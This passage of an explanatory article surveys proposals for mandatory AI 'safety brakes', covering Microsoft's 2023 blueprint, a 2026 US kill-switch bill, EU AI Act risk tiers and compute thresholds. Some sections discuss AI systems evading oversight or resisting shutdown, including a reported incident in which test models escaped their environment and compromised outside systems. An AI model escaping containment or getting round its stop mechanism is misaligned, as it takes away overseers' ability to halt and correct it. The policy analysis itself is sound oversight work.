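# Tiered safety brakes for AI: which systems would need a mandatory stop mechanism

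## What a safety brake is and where the proposal began

In AI policy, a safety brake is any built-in means of slowing, stopping or disengaging an AI system in an emergency. The term comes from machines such as elevators, trains and buses, which have long had emergency brakes, often required by law. Since 2023 some technology companies and legislators have proposed treating AI the same way. Governments would sort AI systems into legal classes, or risk tiers, according to the harm they could do. Whoever builds or runs a system in the top tier would have to show that people can stop it.

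The proposal in this form began with Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), a policy paper usually called the company's blueprint. The most direct attempt to write a stop mechanism into American law is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that two congressmen introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Congress had not passed it by early December.

### Models, products and agents

"AI system" is a loose term, and a brake on one part of a system may leave the rest running. The core of a system is its model, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a developer produces by training software on data. One example is GPT-4, which the company OpenAI released in 2023. Running a trained model to produce an answer or an action is called inference. Most people use models only through a product such as ChatGPT, which sends their request to a model in a data centre and shows them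 the result. Because one model can serve many products, a company that switches off its own product leaves the model running for the others. If the developer switches off the model, every product that relies on it stops working.

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision. A chatbot gives an answer and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent may send an email or change a pump setting itself. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, drew this contrast in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*. He said agents can "work on a problem for you for hours, days", and that more autonomy means less oversight. This difference is much of the case for brakes, because an agent may have taken a hundred further steps before anyone notices the first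 bad one.

The law also has to distinguish providers, which develop AI systems and place them on the market, from deployers, which use them. (American texts tend to call the provider a "developer" and the deployer an "operator" or "deployer".) Suppose a water company buys control software from a vendor, and the software relies on a model from a third firm. The water company can disconnect its pumps from the software but has no access to the model. The model's developer can turn the model off but may not know that any pumps depend on it. TechTarget, a technology news publisher, reported in August 2026 that some companies were asking AI vendors for something like a kill switch in their contracts, and that technology chiefs were unsure who controls the AI inside software they have bought.

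### What braking can mean

The mildest brake is throttling, which reduces a system's speed, computing power or number of users without stopping it, giving people time to investigate. Suspension halts the system, or one customer's use of it, with the intention of restarting it. A shutdown ends operation completely, and a "kill switch" in the strict sense is a brake that does this. Under the House bill, regulators could throttle a model, limit access to it, suspend it or order a complete shutdown, depending on the severity of the threat, according to the Office of Representative Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

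Returning a system to manual control differs from switching it off because the underlying work continues. When a pilot disengages the autopilot, the aircraft keeps flying under the pilot's control. A power grid or a city's traffic lights also have to keep working after the AI stops controlling them, so a person or a simpler automatic control must be ready to take over. Engineers use the term "safe state" for a condition in which a stopped system does no further harm. Switching off a chatbot puts it in a safe state, but switching off software that balances a power grid may not.

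### Microsoft's blueprint of May 2023

Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, presented the blueprint in Washington on 25 May 2023. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked a Senate subcommittee to create a licensing regime for the most powerful AI models. Microsoft endorsed that request and also proposed safety brakes for AI systems that control critical infrastructure, meaning services such as electricity, water and transport whose failure would endanger many people.

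Smith's argument began with elevators, which the public in the 1850s thought too dangerous to ride. At the New York World's Fair in 1854, Elisha Otis cut the cable holding his elevator above a crowd of onlookers, and his new brake caught the car at once. According to Microsoft, this reassured people, and tall buildings and the modern city followed. The paper also cites circuit breakers in houses, emergency brakes on school buses and collision-avoidance equipment in aircraft. It draws the same rule from all of these examples, which is to work out when a new product could get out of control, fit a brake, and make sure the right people will use it quickly.

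The comparison is a fair account of how a frightening technology wins acceptance, but it is weaker as engineering. Otis's brake engaged automatically when the cable lost tension, which was an unambiguous signal, and an elevator car stuck between floors is safe or nearly so. With an AI system, somebody or something first has to recognise that the behaviour is wrong, and halting the system may itself do damage. Microsoft's other examples are closer to the real difficulty because they work in different ways. A circuit breaker trips automatically, while a school bus needs a trained driver to brake. Microsoft wanted elements of both for AI: the system should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and it must be possible to "disengage or deactivate" it when it misbehaves. The company left the rest of the design open because brakes would vary from system to system.

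Microsoft's plan had four steps for governments, the first of which was to define the class of high-risk systems that need a brake. US authorities already listed 16 critical infrastructure sectors, but Microsoft wanted the class to include only AI systems that control the operation of the infrastructure, and not tools such as a utility's customer-service bot. The company suggested four criteria for identifying these systems, based on networks, physical effects, autonomy and the scale of possible harm.

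The second step was to require developers to build brakes into several levels of the system from the start. The paper is inconsistent about who has this duty. In the foreword, Smith assigns it to the systems' operators, but the detailed section assigns it to developers. The difference matters because a developer understands the software but may never have seen the pumping station, while an operator knows the station but may not understand the software.

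The third step would require operators to test and monitor their systems. A model that had done well in general tests would still need a review in the specific product and place where it would be used. Microsoft set a very high standard by saying it should be "provable" that the system lets humans remain in control at all times. That standard is reasonable for a physical switch outside the AI, but much harder to meet if the brake depends on how the model itself behaves.

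Under the fourth step, AI systems that control designated infrastructure could run only in licensed AI data centres, whose operators would be able to intervene if the application's brakes failed. Microsoft said the data centres need not belong to a large cloud company, and that a utility could build its own and qualify for a licence.

Microsoft had a commercial stake in the rules it was proposing, because it sells cloud computing and had built the supercomputer OpenAI used to develop GPT-4. GeekWire, a technology news site, pointed out at the launch that licensing creates barriers which could protect established companies. Microsoft had nearly 350 people working on AI governance, and few competitors could match that. The criticism applies more to the licences than to the brake, because a licence for powerful models would affect anyone hoping to compete with Microsoft or OpenAI, while a duty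 to fit brakes to software that runs power grids would affect only a small number of firms. In an interview that September, GeekWire's *Microsoft president Brad Smith supports plan for AI safety brakes*, Smith acknowledged the danger and said that a regime open to only a few companies would be "a huge step backwards", but he did not say who should be exempt.

### Could an AI system override its brake?

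Microsoft itself raised the objection that a system more capable than people might anticipate their actions and work around the brake. In reply, it cited tests by the Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, which had examined OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for dangerous abilities, including the ability to evade human oversight and become hard to shut down. According to Microsoft, the center concluded that neither model was capable enough to do those things.

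That belief dated from the spring of 2023 and concerned two models. It rested on the systems being too weak to defeat the brake, not on the quality of the brake, so it stops applying as systems improve. Microsoft more or less conceded this by calling for continued testing and by turning, in the next part of the paper, to the regulation of more powerful models.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, found that current systems show early signs of the capabilities relevant to a loss of control, but not at levels that would enable one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, gives the same overall judgement and adds that the evidence for such capabilities is growing. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and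 compromised systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform company.

How reassuring the overall judgement is depends on what "loss of control" means. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two definitions. In the International AI Safety Report, the term applies only to AI that operates outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also covers the risk that humans can no longer reliably shut down a model. The second definition is much easier to meet, and it is the one that matters for a brake, because a system could get past a poorly made stop mechanism when it is needed and still be nowhere near permanent escape.

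### The Senate testimony of September 2023

Smith took the idea to Europe in June 2023. In *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, he linked it to the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, and proposed that the G7 countries put safety brakes into a voluntary code without waiting for legislation. On 12 September he testified before a US Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who had just published a framework for an AI law.

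In his written statement, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) clarified the division of labour that the blueprint had muddled. Developers would build the brakes, and deployers would have to test their systems periodically and prove that they could operate the brakes. The deployers' duties are the more useful addition, since a brake gives little protection if the staff on duty don't know how to use it. Smith also admitted that "relatively few" AI systems yet had the kind of control over critical systems that would call for a brake, and argued for writing the rules before there were more. His clearest example of a system that would need one was a highly capable model used "to access, manage, or control" critical systems. That description combines a powerful model with a dangerous use, while later proposals mostly based the requirement on one or the other.

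Smith told the senators that their framework recognised the role of safety brakes. The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), which the Office of Senator Blumenthal published, does use the phrase, but to mean that companies should tell people when AI is making decisions about them and give them a right to human review. This would help someone whose loan application a computer had turned down, but it would not stop an AI system, so the company and the senators agreed more on the term than on the policy.

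The questioning explored the difficulties further than the prepared statements had. In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), Senator Jon Ossoff asked what exactly a law would regulate and who would hold the licence. Smith named three layers (the model, the application and the data centre) and said that AI controlling something like the electrical grid might need safety systems at one, two or all three. He said the licence would mostly be for deployment and compared it to the certificate Boeing must obtain before an airline can fly a new aircraft, which puts the burden on the model's developer.

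William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, preferred to base regulation on how a model is used. He said a model that chooses a medical procedure can do grave harm, while one that sets a building's temperature can do little. He added that the weights of even very large models fit on a USB drive, so governments could regulate use far more easily than creation. A few minutes earlier, Smith had described a cheap open-source model from a university that does only four things well but that someone could use to create the next pandemic virus. Neither a rule for the most powerful models nor one for critical infrastructure would cover it.

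Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that lawmakers who go "straight to putting up guardrails" never ask whether a particular system should exist at all. Safety brakes are open to this criticism because requiring one assumes that the system will go into service. Hartzog's examples of systems to prohibit, such as emotion recognition and predictive policing, do harm when they work as intended, so an emergency stop would not remedy that harm.

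### Two lines of descent

After 2023, the idea split into separate approaches. One starts from dangerous uses, and its main example is the EU AI Act, which classifies systems largely by purpose. Under this approach, a simple program that opens sluice gates can face strict requirements that don't apply to a far more capable chatbot.

The other line of proposals targets powerful models. Microsoft's blueprint already proposed licences for "highly capable" models and suggested identifying them at first by the computing power used in training. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework combined the two lines, covering both sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition, according to the Office of Senator Blumenthal. Two years later, the same senators proposed a bill focused on advanced models. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval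 framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would keep these models off the market until they met federal safety criteria. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* adds that the tests would cover weaponisation and loss of control. The AI Kill Switch Act also belongs to this line because it selects systems by development cost and revenue. Its sponsor Ted Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants it passed in the session between the November election and the new Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

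Each line misses cases that the other covers. A rule about powerful models will not cover a small, old program that controls a dam, and a rule about uses is hard to apply to a case like OpenAI's in July 2026, when the models were in a test and nobody had put them in charge of anything.

Whichever starting point lawmakers choose, they have to decide which systems need a brake and who draws up the list. They also have to decide when stopping a system is safer than letting it run, how reliable the brake must be, and whether it belongs in the application, the model or the data centre. Someone must have the authority to use the brake, based on evidence that is strong enough to justify the disruption and available in time to act on. Lawmakers also need a way to find out before an emergency if a company's brake does not work.

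## Sorting AI systems by what they are used for

One way to decide which AI systems need a brake is by what they are used for. Microsoft's blueprint and the EU AI Act both start with how a system is used, but they rely on different evidence of that use. Microsoft described features that a regulator could check in a working system. The EU relies more on the provider's written statement of its product's purpose, and on whether that purpose appears in a list.

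### The blueprint's four criteria

Microsoft suggested starting with AI systems that have four features, which it offered only as a basis for discussion. Their decisions or actions affect large networks, they take in physical data or control physical equipment, they run with little or no human direction, and they could well cause physical, economic or environmental damage on a large scale.

The company did not say whether a system needs all four features or only one. The "and" before the last item suggests all four. But the sentence before the list suggests that one is enough, because it mentions highly capable systems, increasingly autonomous systems and systems that cross "the digital-physical divide" as if each were a separate kind worth watching.

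The size of the tier depends on whether one feature is enough for a system to qualify. If it is, a smart thermostat would qualify because it directs a physical output, and a spam filter on a national email service would because it acts on a large network. Nearly every chatbot would qualify too, since nobody approves each reply. Microsoft can't have meant this, because it wanted to leave out customer-service bots.

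Requiring all four criteria gives a short list that is much closer to the one Microsoft seems to have had in mind, but the list has gaps. If software that clears payments between banks failed, it could cause huge economic harm, which the fourth criterion expressly counts. But the software changes only records, so it arguably fails the physical criterion. An AI system that advises a grid engineer is also a doubtful case. If the engineer accepts every recommendation within seconds, the software is running the grid in practice, but its owner can say that a person makes the decisions. Adding someone who clicks "approve" might be enough to take the system out of the tier.

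A better rule would require the potential for large-scale harm plus at least one of the other three features. The payment software would then qualify because it acts on a large network, and the advisory system because it handles physical data, while the thermostat would still be excluded. The harm criterion would still decide most cases, though, and it is the vaguest of the four. Microsoft gave no figures for "large-scale" or "significant", and whether a system could do that much damage is roughly what the regulator is trying to find out. The company proposed that the government define the class, so at least the seller would not make the decision.

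### The EU's two routes to high-risk status

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the Act's four levels of risk as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The EU bans practices at the unacceptable level, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are legal but must meet the Act's strictest requirements, including human oversight with the ability to stop the system. The Act does not require this for limited-risk systems, so whether a system must have a brake depends almost entirely on the rules for classifying it as high-risk.

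The most detailed guide is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. As the Commission notes, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Jones Day, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), expects national market surveillance authorities to use them as a benchmark. The Commission set a deadline of 23 June for public comments, then extended it by a month. Its help page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still presents the text as a draft awaiting adoption.

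Article 6 of the Act has two routes into the tier. The product route covers AI in goods that EU safety law already regulates, and it applies only if two conditions are met. First, the AI must be a product regulated by a law listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of one. These laws cover machinery, toys, pressure equipment, medical devices and other goods, including elevators, from which Microsoft took the idea of a safety brake. Second, the product must be of a kind that an independent body has to check before sale. Some Annex I laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check by following official standards, but according to the European Commission this does not lower the product's tier.

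For high-risk AI systems in some products, including cars and aircraft, only a handful of the AI Act's articles apply, and the technical duties come from the sector's own law. A lane-keeping system in a car can therefore be high-risk without the AI Act itself requiring a way to stop it. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a briefing from a French workplace-safety organisation, describes a plan to treat machinery similarly by writing the technical obligations for high-risk AI into the EU's machinery law.

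The other route is a list of uses in Annex III, which applies even if no product law does. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. The Act names particular uses within each area, so being used in one of them does not by itself make a system high-risk. The list is closed, and the Commission can change it only through a formal procedure.

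Apart from critical infrastructure, the areas mostly concern decisions about individual people, such as who gets a job interview, a loan or a place at a university. The EU designed the tier to protect fundamental rights as well as physical safety, so a program that sorts CVs must have a stop mechanism, just like one that guards an industrial robot. Microsoft's criteria would not cover the CV program.

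### The critical infrastructure entry

This entry in Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of electricity, gas, heating and water supplies, road traffic, and critical digital infrastructure such as data centres. The European Commission says these systems are included because their failure could endanger life and health on a large scale and appreciably disrupt social and economic activity. The entry excludes safety components for nuclear energy production because separate EU law governs nuclear power.

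The draft narrows the entry to AI systems used by organisations that a member state has formally identified as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on protecting essential services. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by another law firm, McCann FitzGerald, concludes that the same system falls outside the tier if its operator has no such designation. Two water companies could therefore run identical software on identical pumps, with only one having to meet the AI Act's requirements.

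The condition is partly reasonable because a fault at a small utility usually affects fewer people, though it can still poison a town. The condition also makes compliance harder for vendors, who may not know which of their customers a government has designated. The Commission replies that a designated operator can require compliance in its purchase contract without revealing its status, and that a vendor can choose to build to the high-risk standard for all customers. Both solutions depend on someone raising the matter before the sale.

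A larger difficulty lies in the words "safety component". In ordinary English they describe something that protects, like a fire alarm or a pressure valve, and the draft stays close to that meaning. To qualify, an AI system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The European Commission lists six ways of doing so:

- detecting dangerous situations
- detecting a need for maintenance or inspection where neglect could directly lead to harm
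- preventing harm
- controlling or limiting harm
- mitigating the consequences of harm
- controlling or supervising another system that has a safety function

The entry excludes systems that only inform, support, organise or optimise, and systems used only for cybersecurity. Anyone classifying a system should also consider whether a backup could prevent damage if the AI failed.

This produces an odd result for a policy about brakes, because several of the Commission's clearest examples of high-risk AI are themselves protective devices. They include a system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, a pressure sensor in a water network, and a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges, a function that the Commission compares to an emergency button. The draft most plainly covers software that protects infrastructure, whereas Microsoft was worried about software that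 operates it. In an emergency, people would seldom want to start by switching off a protective system such as a fire alarm.

### Purpose and the consequences of failure

The AI Act's definition of a safety component is wider than the everyday meaning. A component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

For the purpose test, an assessor reads the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. For the failure test, the assessor studies how the system is built, how it can break and what happens when it does. The European Commission acknowledges that providers have a high degree of control over the result of the purpose test because they define the purpose. They have less control over the result of the failure test, according to the Commission.

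Suppose an AI system adjusts the burner in a household gas appliance to save fuel. The system fails the purpose test because saving fuel is not a safety function. But the Commission would still call it a safety component if a fault could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or an explosion. A program that learns when a family is at home and schedules the heating accordingly would meet neither test if the worst outcome is a cold evening or a higher bill.

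The failure test is clearly the better way to decide which systems need a brake, because the damage a runaway system can do has little to do with how its manual describes it. Besides outright breakdowns, the Commission can count wrong outputs, delays, loss of service and gradual drift in performance as failures, provided the danger is more than theoretical.

But the European Commission applies the failure test consistently only on the product route. In the draft's chapter on critical infrastructure, it wrote that an AI system should count as a safety component "only if" it performs one of the six protective functions. That rule omits the failure test, although the Commission uses the test to explain some of the examples. For instance, it justifies including a system that controls traffic signals by describing the collisions and blocked ambulances that a malfunction could cause.

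The EU changed the law two months after publishing the draft. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July. According to its preamble, the old definition of a safety component was unclear and risked bringing too many systems into the high-risk tier. The amending articles, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), now define a safety function as an intended purpose of preventing or mitigating risks to health and safety. A new paragraph in Article 6 excludes AI that serves only the non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.

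The paragraph after it partly reverses the exclusion. An AI system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. This applies "for the purposes of this Regulation", so it covers critical infrastructure as well as products. It is hard to see how the Commission can keep its "only if" in the final guidelines. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* says the new paragraphs apply from 2 August 2028, later than the December 2027 date for the uses in Annex III. The failure test doesn't depend on them, though, because it was already in the definition.

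The wording also leaves a smaller gap for property damage. The definition covers danger to people or property, but the paragraph that brings excluded systems back refers only to health and safety. On a literal reading, an optimiser that could burn out electrical transformers without hurting anybody might stay outside the tier, even though a utility would presumably want to be able to stop it.

### The exception for minor tasks

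Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk tier even though its use appears in Annex III. The exception does not apply to the product route. A provider has to show that the system meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
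- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

The exception exists because such systems do not materially influence the decision. The European Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly. A program that files visa documents into fixed folders qualifies for the exception, but one that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" does not, because the label may influence the official. A system that profiles individuals never qualifies. Providers decide for themselves whether a system meets a condition, and if it does, there is no separate check on whether it could still do significant harm.

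The draft also closes a loophole that would let a company avoid the rules by splitting one high-risk system into several modules that each look harmless. The Commission would assess the modules together if their joint output materially influences a decision. The same rule would apply to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. For example, a regulator would have to consider the combined actions of a scheduling agent and a diagnostic agent at a power station, even if each seemed minor on its own.

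McCann FitzGerald expects the exception to matter little for critical infrastructure. An AI system that directly protects a plant does far more than filing or preparation. Companies that want to stay out of the tier will argue earlier in the process that their system is not a safety component.

### Similar systems in different tiers

A classification rule is only useful if different people applying it to the same system reach the same answer. The European Commission's examples give a rough idea of how hard that will be. In the part on electricity, the Commission describes nine systems and puts two in the high-risk tier.

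One of those two detects anomalies in data patterns during the operation of a grid, in order to monitor critical functions and support decisions about them. One of the seven systems outside the tier also detects such anomalies, so that a human operator can check them. The Commission excludes it because it only enriches the operator's decision-making, but a system that supports decisions does that too. The excluded system's output may serve as the basis for later improvements to the grid. That would be a real difference if it were the output's only use, but the text doesn't limit it to that.

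The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with a principle earlier in the same draft. The Commission states that human involvement does not affect whether a use falls under Annex III, and that a provider cannot escape the tier simply by adding a person. This solves the problem of the "approve" button, which weakens Microsoft's autonomy criterion. In the electricity examples, however, having a human operator again seems to help keep a system out of the tier.

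Maintenance software is another borderline case. Detecting worn parts is one of the six protective functions if neglecting them could directly lead to physical harm. Yet the Commission excludes a program that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines because existing safety systems keep working independently of it. That reason is sensible, but it depends on the pipeline's other safety systems, so a vendor selling the same program to two pipeline companies would need to know what backup each has.

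The most debatable exclusion is a system that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand on the grid, for example every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead those relying on the forecast, affect the stability of the grid and disrupt the electricity supply, but it excludes the system from the tier because it sees no direct link to harm. An engineer who applied the failure test could reasonably include it.

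The list puts two anomaly detectors with nearly the same description in different tiers, and companies that read it in good faith will probably put similar products of their own in different tiers too. Drafting inconsistencies like this one do not show how often real assessors disagree. Measuring that would take a trial in which several assessors classify the same systems separately and compare their answers.

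### Four systems put through the tests

The table applies the tests to four systems, one of them at two points in its lifecycle. The EU columns combine the amended law with the Commission's draft and assume the operator is a designated critical entity.

| System | All four of Microsoft's features? | EU purpose test | EU failure test | Likely EU result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid dispatch controller | Yes | Doubtful | Probably met | Probably high-risk |
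| Water company's customer chatbot | No | Not met | Not met in normal use | Not high-risk |
| Traffic-signal optimiser that sets the lights | Yes, if it covers a large city | Met | Met | High-risk |
| Coding agent as sold | No | Not met | Not met | Not high-risk if the vendor limits its purpose clearly |
| Same agent with access to plant controls | Yes, at a large plant | Depends on its task | Probably met | Probably high-risk |

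**The grid dispatch controller** is software that decides how much each power station should generate and sends the instructions itself. It is the kind of system Microsoft had in mind, and it clearly has all four features. Its status under the EU rules is less certain. The provider will probably describe its purpose as meeting demand at the lowest cost, which is optimisation rather than protection. The provider can also point out that the Commission excludes a system that optimises the grid by forecasting demand, because other equipment handles the core safety functions, and that the grid has its own protective switches.

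The case for including the controller is stronger. The forecasting program only predicts, while the controller acts, so a fault in the controller could lead to a blackout much more directly. The Commission also includes a system that only supports decisions about load distribution and grid stability, and it would be strange to require a brake on that system but not on software that makes the decisions. But none of the nine electricity examples is a system that controls the flow of power. The final guidelines could fix this by adding one.

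**The water company's customer chatbot** answers questions about bills and appointments. It has no protective purpose, and a fault will usually cause no more than annoyance. It is therefore low-risk under the draft, and Microsoft also names customer service agents as low-risk. The chatbot would fall into the top tier only if meeting any one of the four criteria were enough.

Even so, the failure test needs some limit. If the water supply were contaminated and the chatbot told customers the water was safe to drink, people could fall ill. The company could argue, probably correctly, that a customer line is not part of the "management and operation" of the water supply. Its argument would be weaker if control-room staff began to rely on the same chatbot. The Commission puts a real-time translation tool in the high-risk tier when transport staff need it for communication between drivers and the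 control centre, so a system can qualify without moving any equipment.

The Commission's draft excludes a platform that analyses traffic and offers insights without directly triggering any change on the road, but includes a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights. A single product may be able to do both, with an administrator choosing whether it recommends signal timings or applies them. Changing that setting could move the product from one tier to the other.

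The optimiser's tier also depends on its surroundings. Traffic signals commonly have separate hardware that prevents crossing streams of traffic from getting a green light at the same time. Under the draft, assessors are to take such backups into account, but the Commission puts signal control in the high-risk tier without discussing them. That classification seems right, because the hardware would not prevent gridlock or a blocked ambulance, two of the dangers the Commission mentions. However, a small town's optimiser falls outside the tier if the town's road authority is not a designated critical entity.

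Suppose a water utility buys an AI agent that writes and runs software for its IT department. A year later, an engineer gives the agent a login to the control network so that it can tune the pumps. The product is the same, but a mistake can now change the pressure in the mains. When the utility bought the agent, autonomy was the only one of Microsoft's four features it certainly had. If the plant is large enough, the agent now has all four.

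The EU assessment begins with the vendor's description of the product. An agent sold only for programming would be outside the high-risk tier because Annex III does not list that use. But if a vendor presents its agent as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended, especially when they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in one line of the terms of service will not be enough if the marketing shows the agent running a power station.

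If the vendor has been careful, responsibility shifts to the utility when its engineer connects the agent. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, whoever changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on a provider's duties. The utility would have to meet the requirements for human oversight, including a way to stop the agent, although it did not build the agent and cannot see inside the model. Whether the change makes the agent high-risk depends again on the safety-component tests. Tuning pumps to save electricity is optimisation, so the case for treating the agent as high-risk depends on what would happen if the tuning went wrong.

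Under the Digital Omnibus, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the original provider must give the utility technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and ways of failing, and allow technical access for testing. The provider is exempt if it "clearly specified" that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The statement that keeps a vendor out of the top tier can therefore also exempt it from helping the customer who needs to build the brake. Another paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of the AI inside it to agree in writing on information and technical access. The amendments do not explain how the two provisions fit together, so a utility would be wise to settle the point in its contract before connecting the agent to a pump.

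The change may also go unnoticed. Under the draft, a provider classifies a system before placing it on the market or putting it into service, but here the danger increases without a sale or installation. An engineer changes a permission, possibly for an afternoon's work, and may not know that this has made the utility a provider under EU law. Microsoft's criteria describe the agent's new position more accurately than its sales documents do, but they help only if someone applies them again.

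A simpler safeguard would be for a utility to block any AI system from changing settings on its control network until staff had classified the system in its new role and tested a way to disconnect it. A regulator could check compliance by comparing the lists of accounts that can issue commands to the plant and systems the utility has assessed.

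## Sorting AI systems by training cost, revenue and capability

Rules based on use work badly for general-purpose models. A developer offers the same model to people who write wedding speeches and people who run factories. The developer cannot list every use in advance, and some dangerous uses are discovered only after release. Several American proposals therefore classify models by the computing power used to train them, the revenue they generate or what they can do.

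Supporters of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, argued for this approach in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* They accepted that no model at the time could do what they feared most, such as helping to create weapons of mass destruction or causing $500 million of damage through cyberattacks. But they thought models trained in the next couple of years might, and they wanted developers to take precautions during training. The argument suits brakes particularly well, because developers should already have a brake when a dangerous ability first appears.

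Nobody can measure the danger of a model that doesn't exist yet, so lawmakers need a measurable proxy. Most have chosen money or computing power.

### The tests in the AI Kill Switch Act

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would apply to a company that meets all of these conditions:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, or a product that incorporates one.
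- It offers the technology to third parties, for example through a hosted service or a programming interface.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The bill would cover few companies. A lawyer told TechTarget that the revenue threshold is "very, very high" and should calm fears that the bill will apply to ordinary deployers. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing on sale would be exempt, however capable its model.

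It is also unclear whether the $500 million must come from one model or from all of a company's expensive models together. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes the test as revenue from a single model. On that reading, a model first sold in January would have no revenue from the previous year, so its developer would not have to fit a brake until the following January at the earliest.

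The broader reading fits the text better. The requirement to be able to stop inference applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity", so a company that qualifies through its older products would seem to need a brake on its new ones too. It would probably also need one on unreleased models, since the definition of a covered technology depends only on computing cost. This matters because one of the two models in OpenAI's July incident was unreleased, according to Tom's Hardware.

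The thresholds could soon change, because the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would have to update the definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary would have to weigh the burden on small businesses and the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI in national security, including cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities. The Secretary would also have to consider the technology's capabilities, its deployment, how its developer makes the weights available, and anything else the Secretary considers relevant.

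The bill does not limit how the Secretary can revise the criteria each year. A Secretary could replace the $100 million threshold with a capability test, or raise it until no company qualified. Annual revision makes sense for a technology that changes this fast, but a developer starting a long training run could not be sure which rules would apply when it finished.

The Secretary could not remove an exemption for entities that operate the technology, or offer it to others, only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Under the original thresholds the exemption would hardly matter, because a company that earns $500 million from a model is running it commercially. But if a later rule dropped the revenue test, a charity that gave away access to a very capable model would still be exempt.

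### What $100 million of computing buys

Other laws set their thresholds in operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs. To compare the federal bill with them, one has to convert dollars into operations:

operations = (budget ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 seconds × useful operations per second

At $2.50 an hour for an H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, $100 million buys 40 million chip-hours, or 1.44×10¹¹ chip-seconds. In a large training run, each chip might perform 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of its rated peak, for a total of about 5.8×10²⁵ operations.

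That figure lies between two thresholds already in law. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which brings duties separate from those of the use-based high-risk tier (Ansari 2026, *Beyond Training*). California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations. At $2.50 an hour, a training run at the EU's threshold would cost about $17 million and one at California's about $174 million. The federal bill would therefore cover some models that California's law leaves out, provided they earn enough.

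The price is the least certain part of the calculation. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although many people in the industry had expected prices to fall steeply as newer chips arrived. For mid-October, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a median advertised price of $3.53 and a transaction price of $2.74. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) puts the November median for on-demand rental at $3.92.

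| H100 price per hour | Chip-hours for $100 million | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| $1.25 (half the example price) | 80 million | 1.15×10²⁶ |
| $1.70 (one-year contract, October 2025) | 59 million | 8.5×10²⁵ |
| $2.35 (one-year contract, March 2026) | 43 million | 6.1×10²⁵ |
| $2.50 (example price) | 40 million | 5.8×10²⁵ |
| $2.74 (transactions, October 2026) | 36 million | 5.3×10²⁵ |
| $3.53 (advertised, October 2026) | 28 million | 4.1×10²⁵ |
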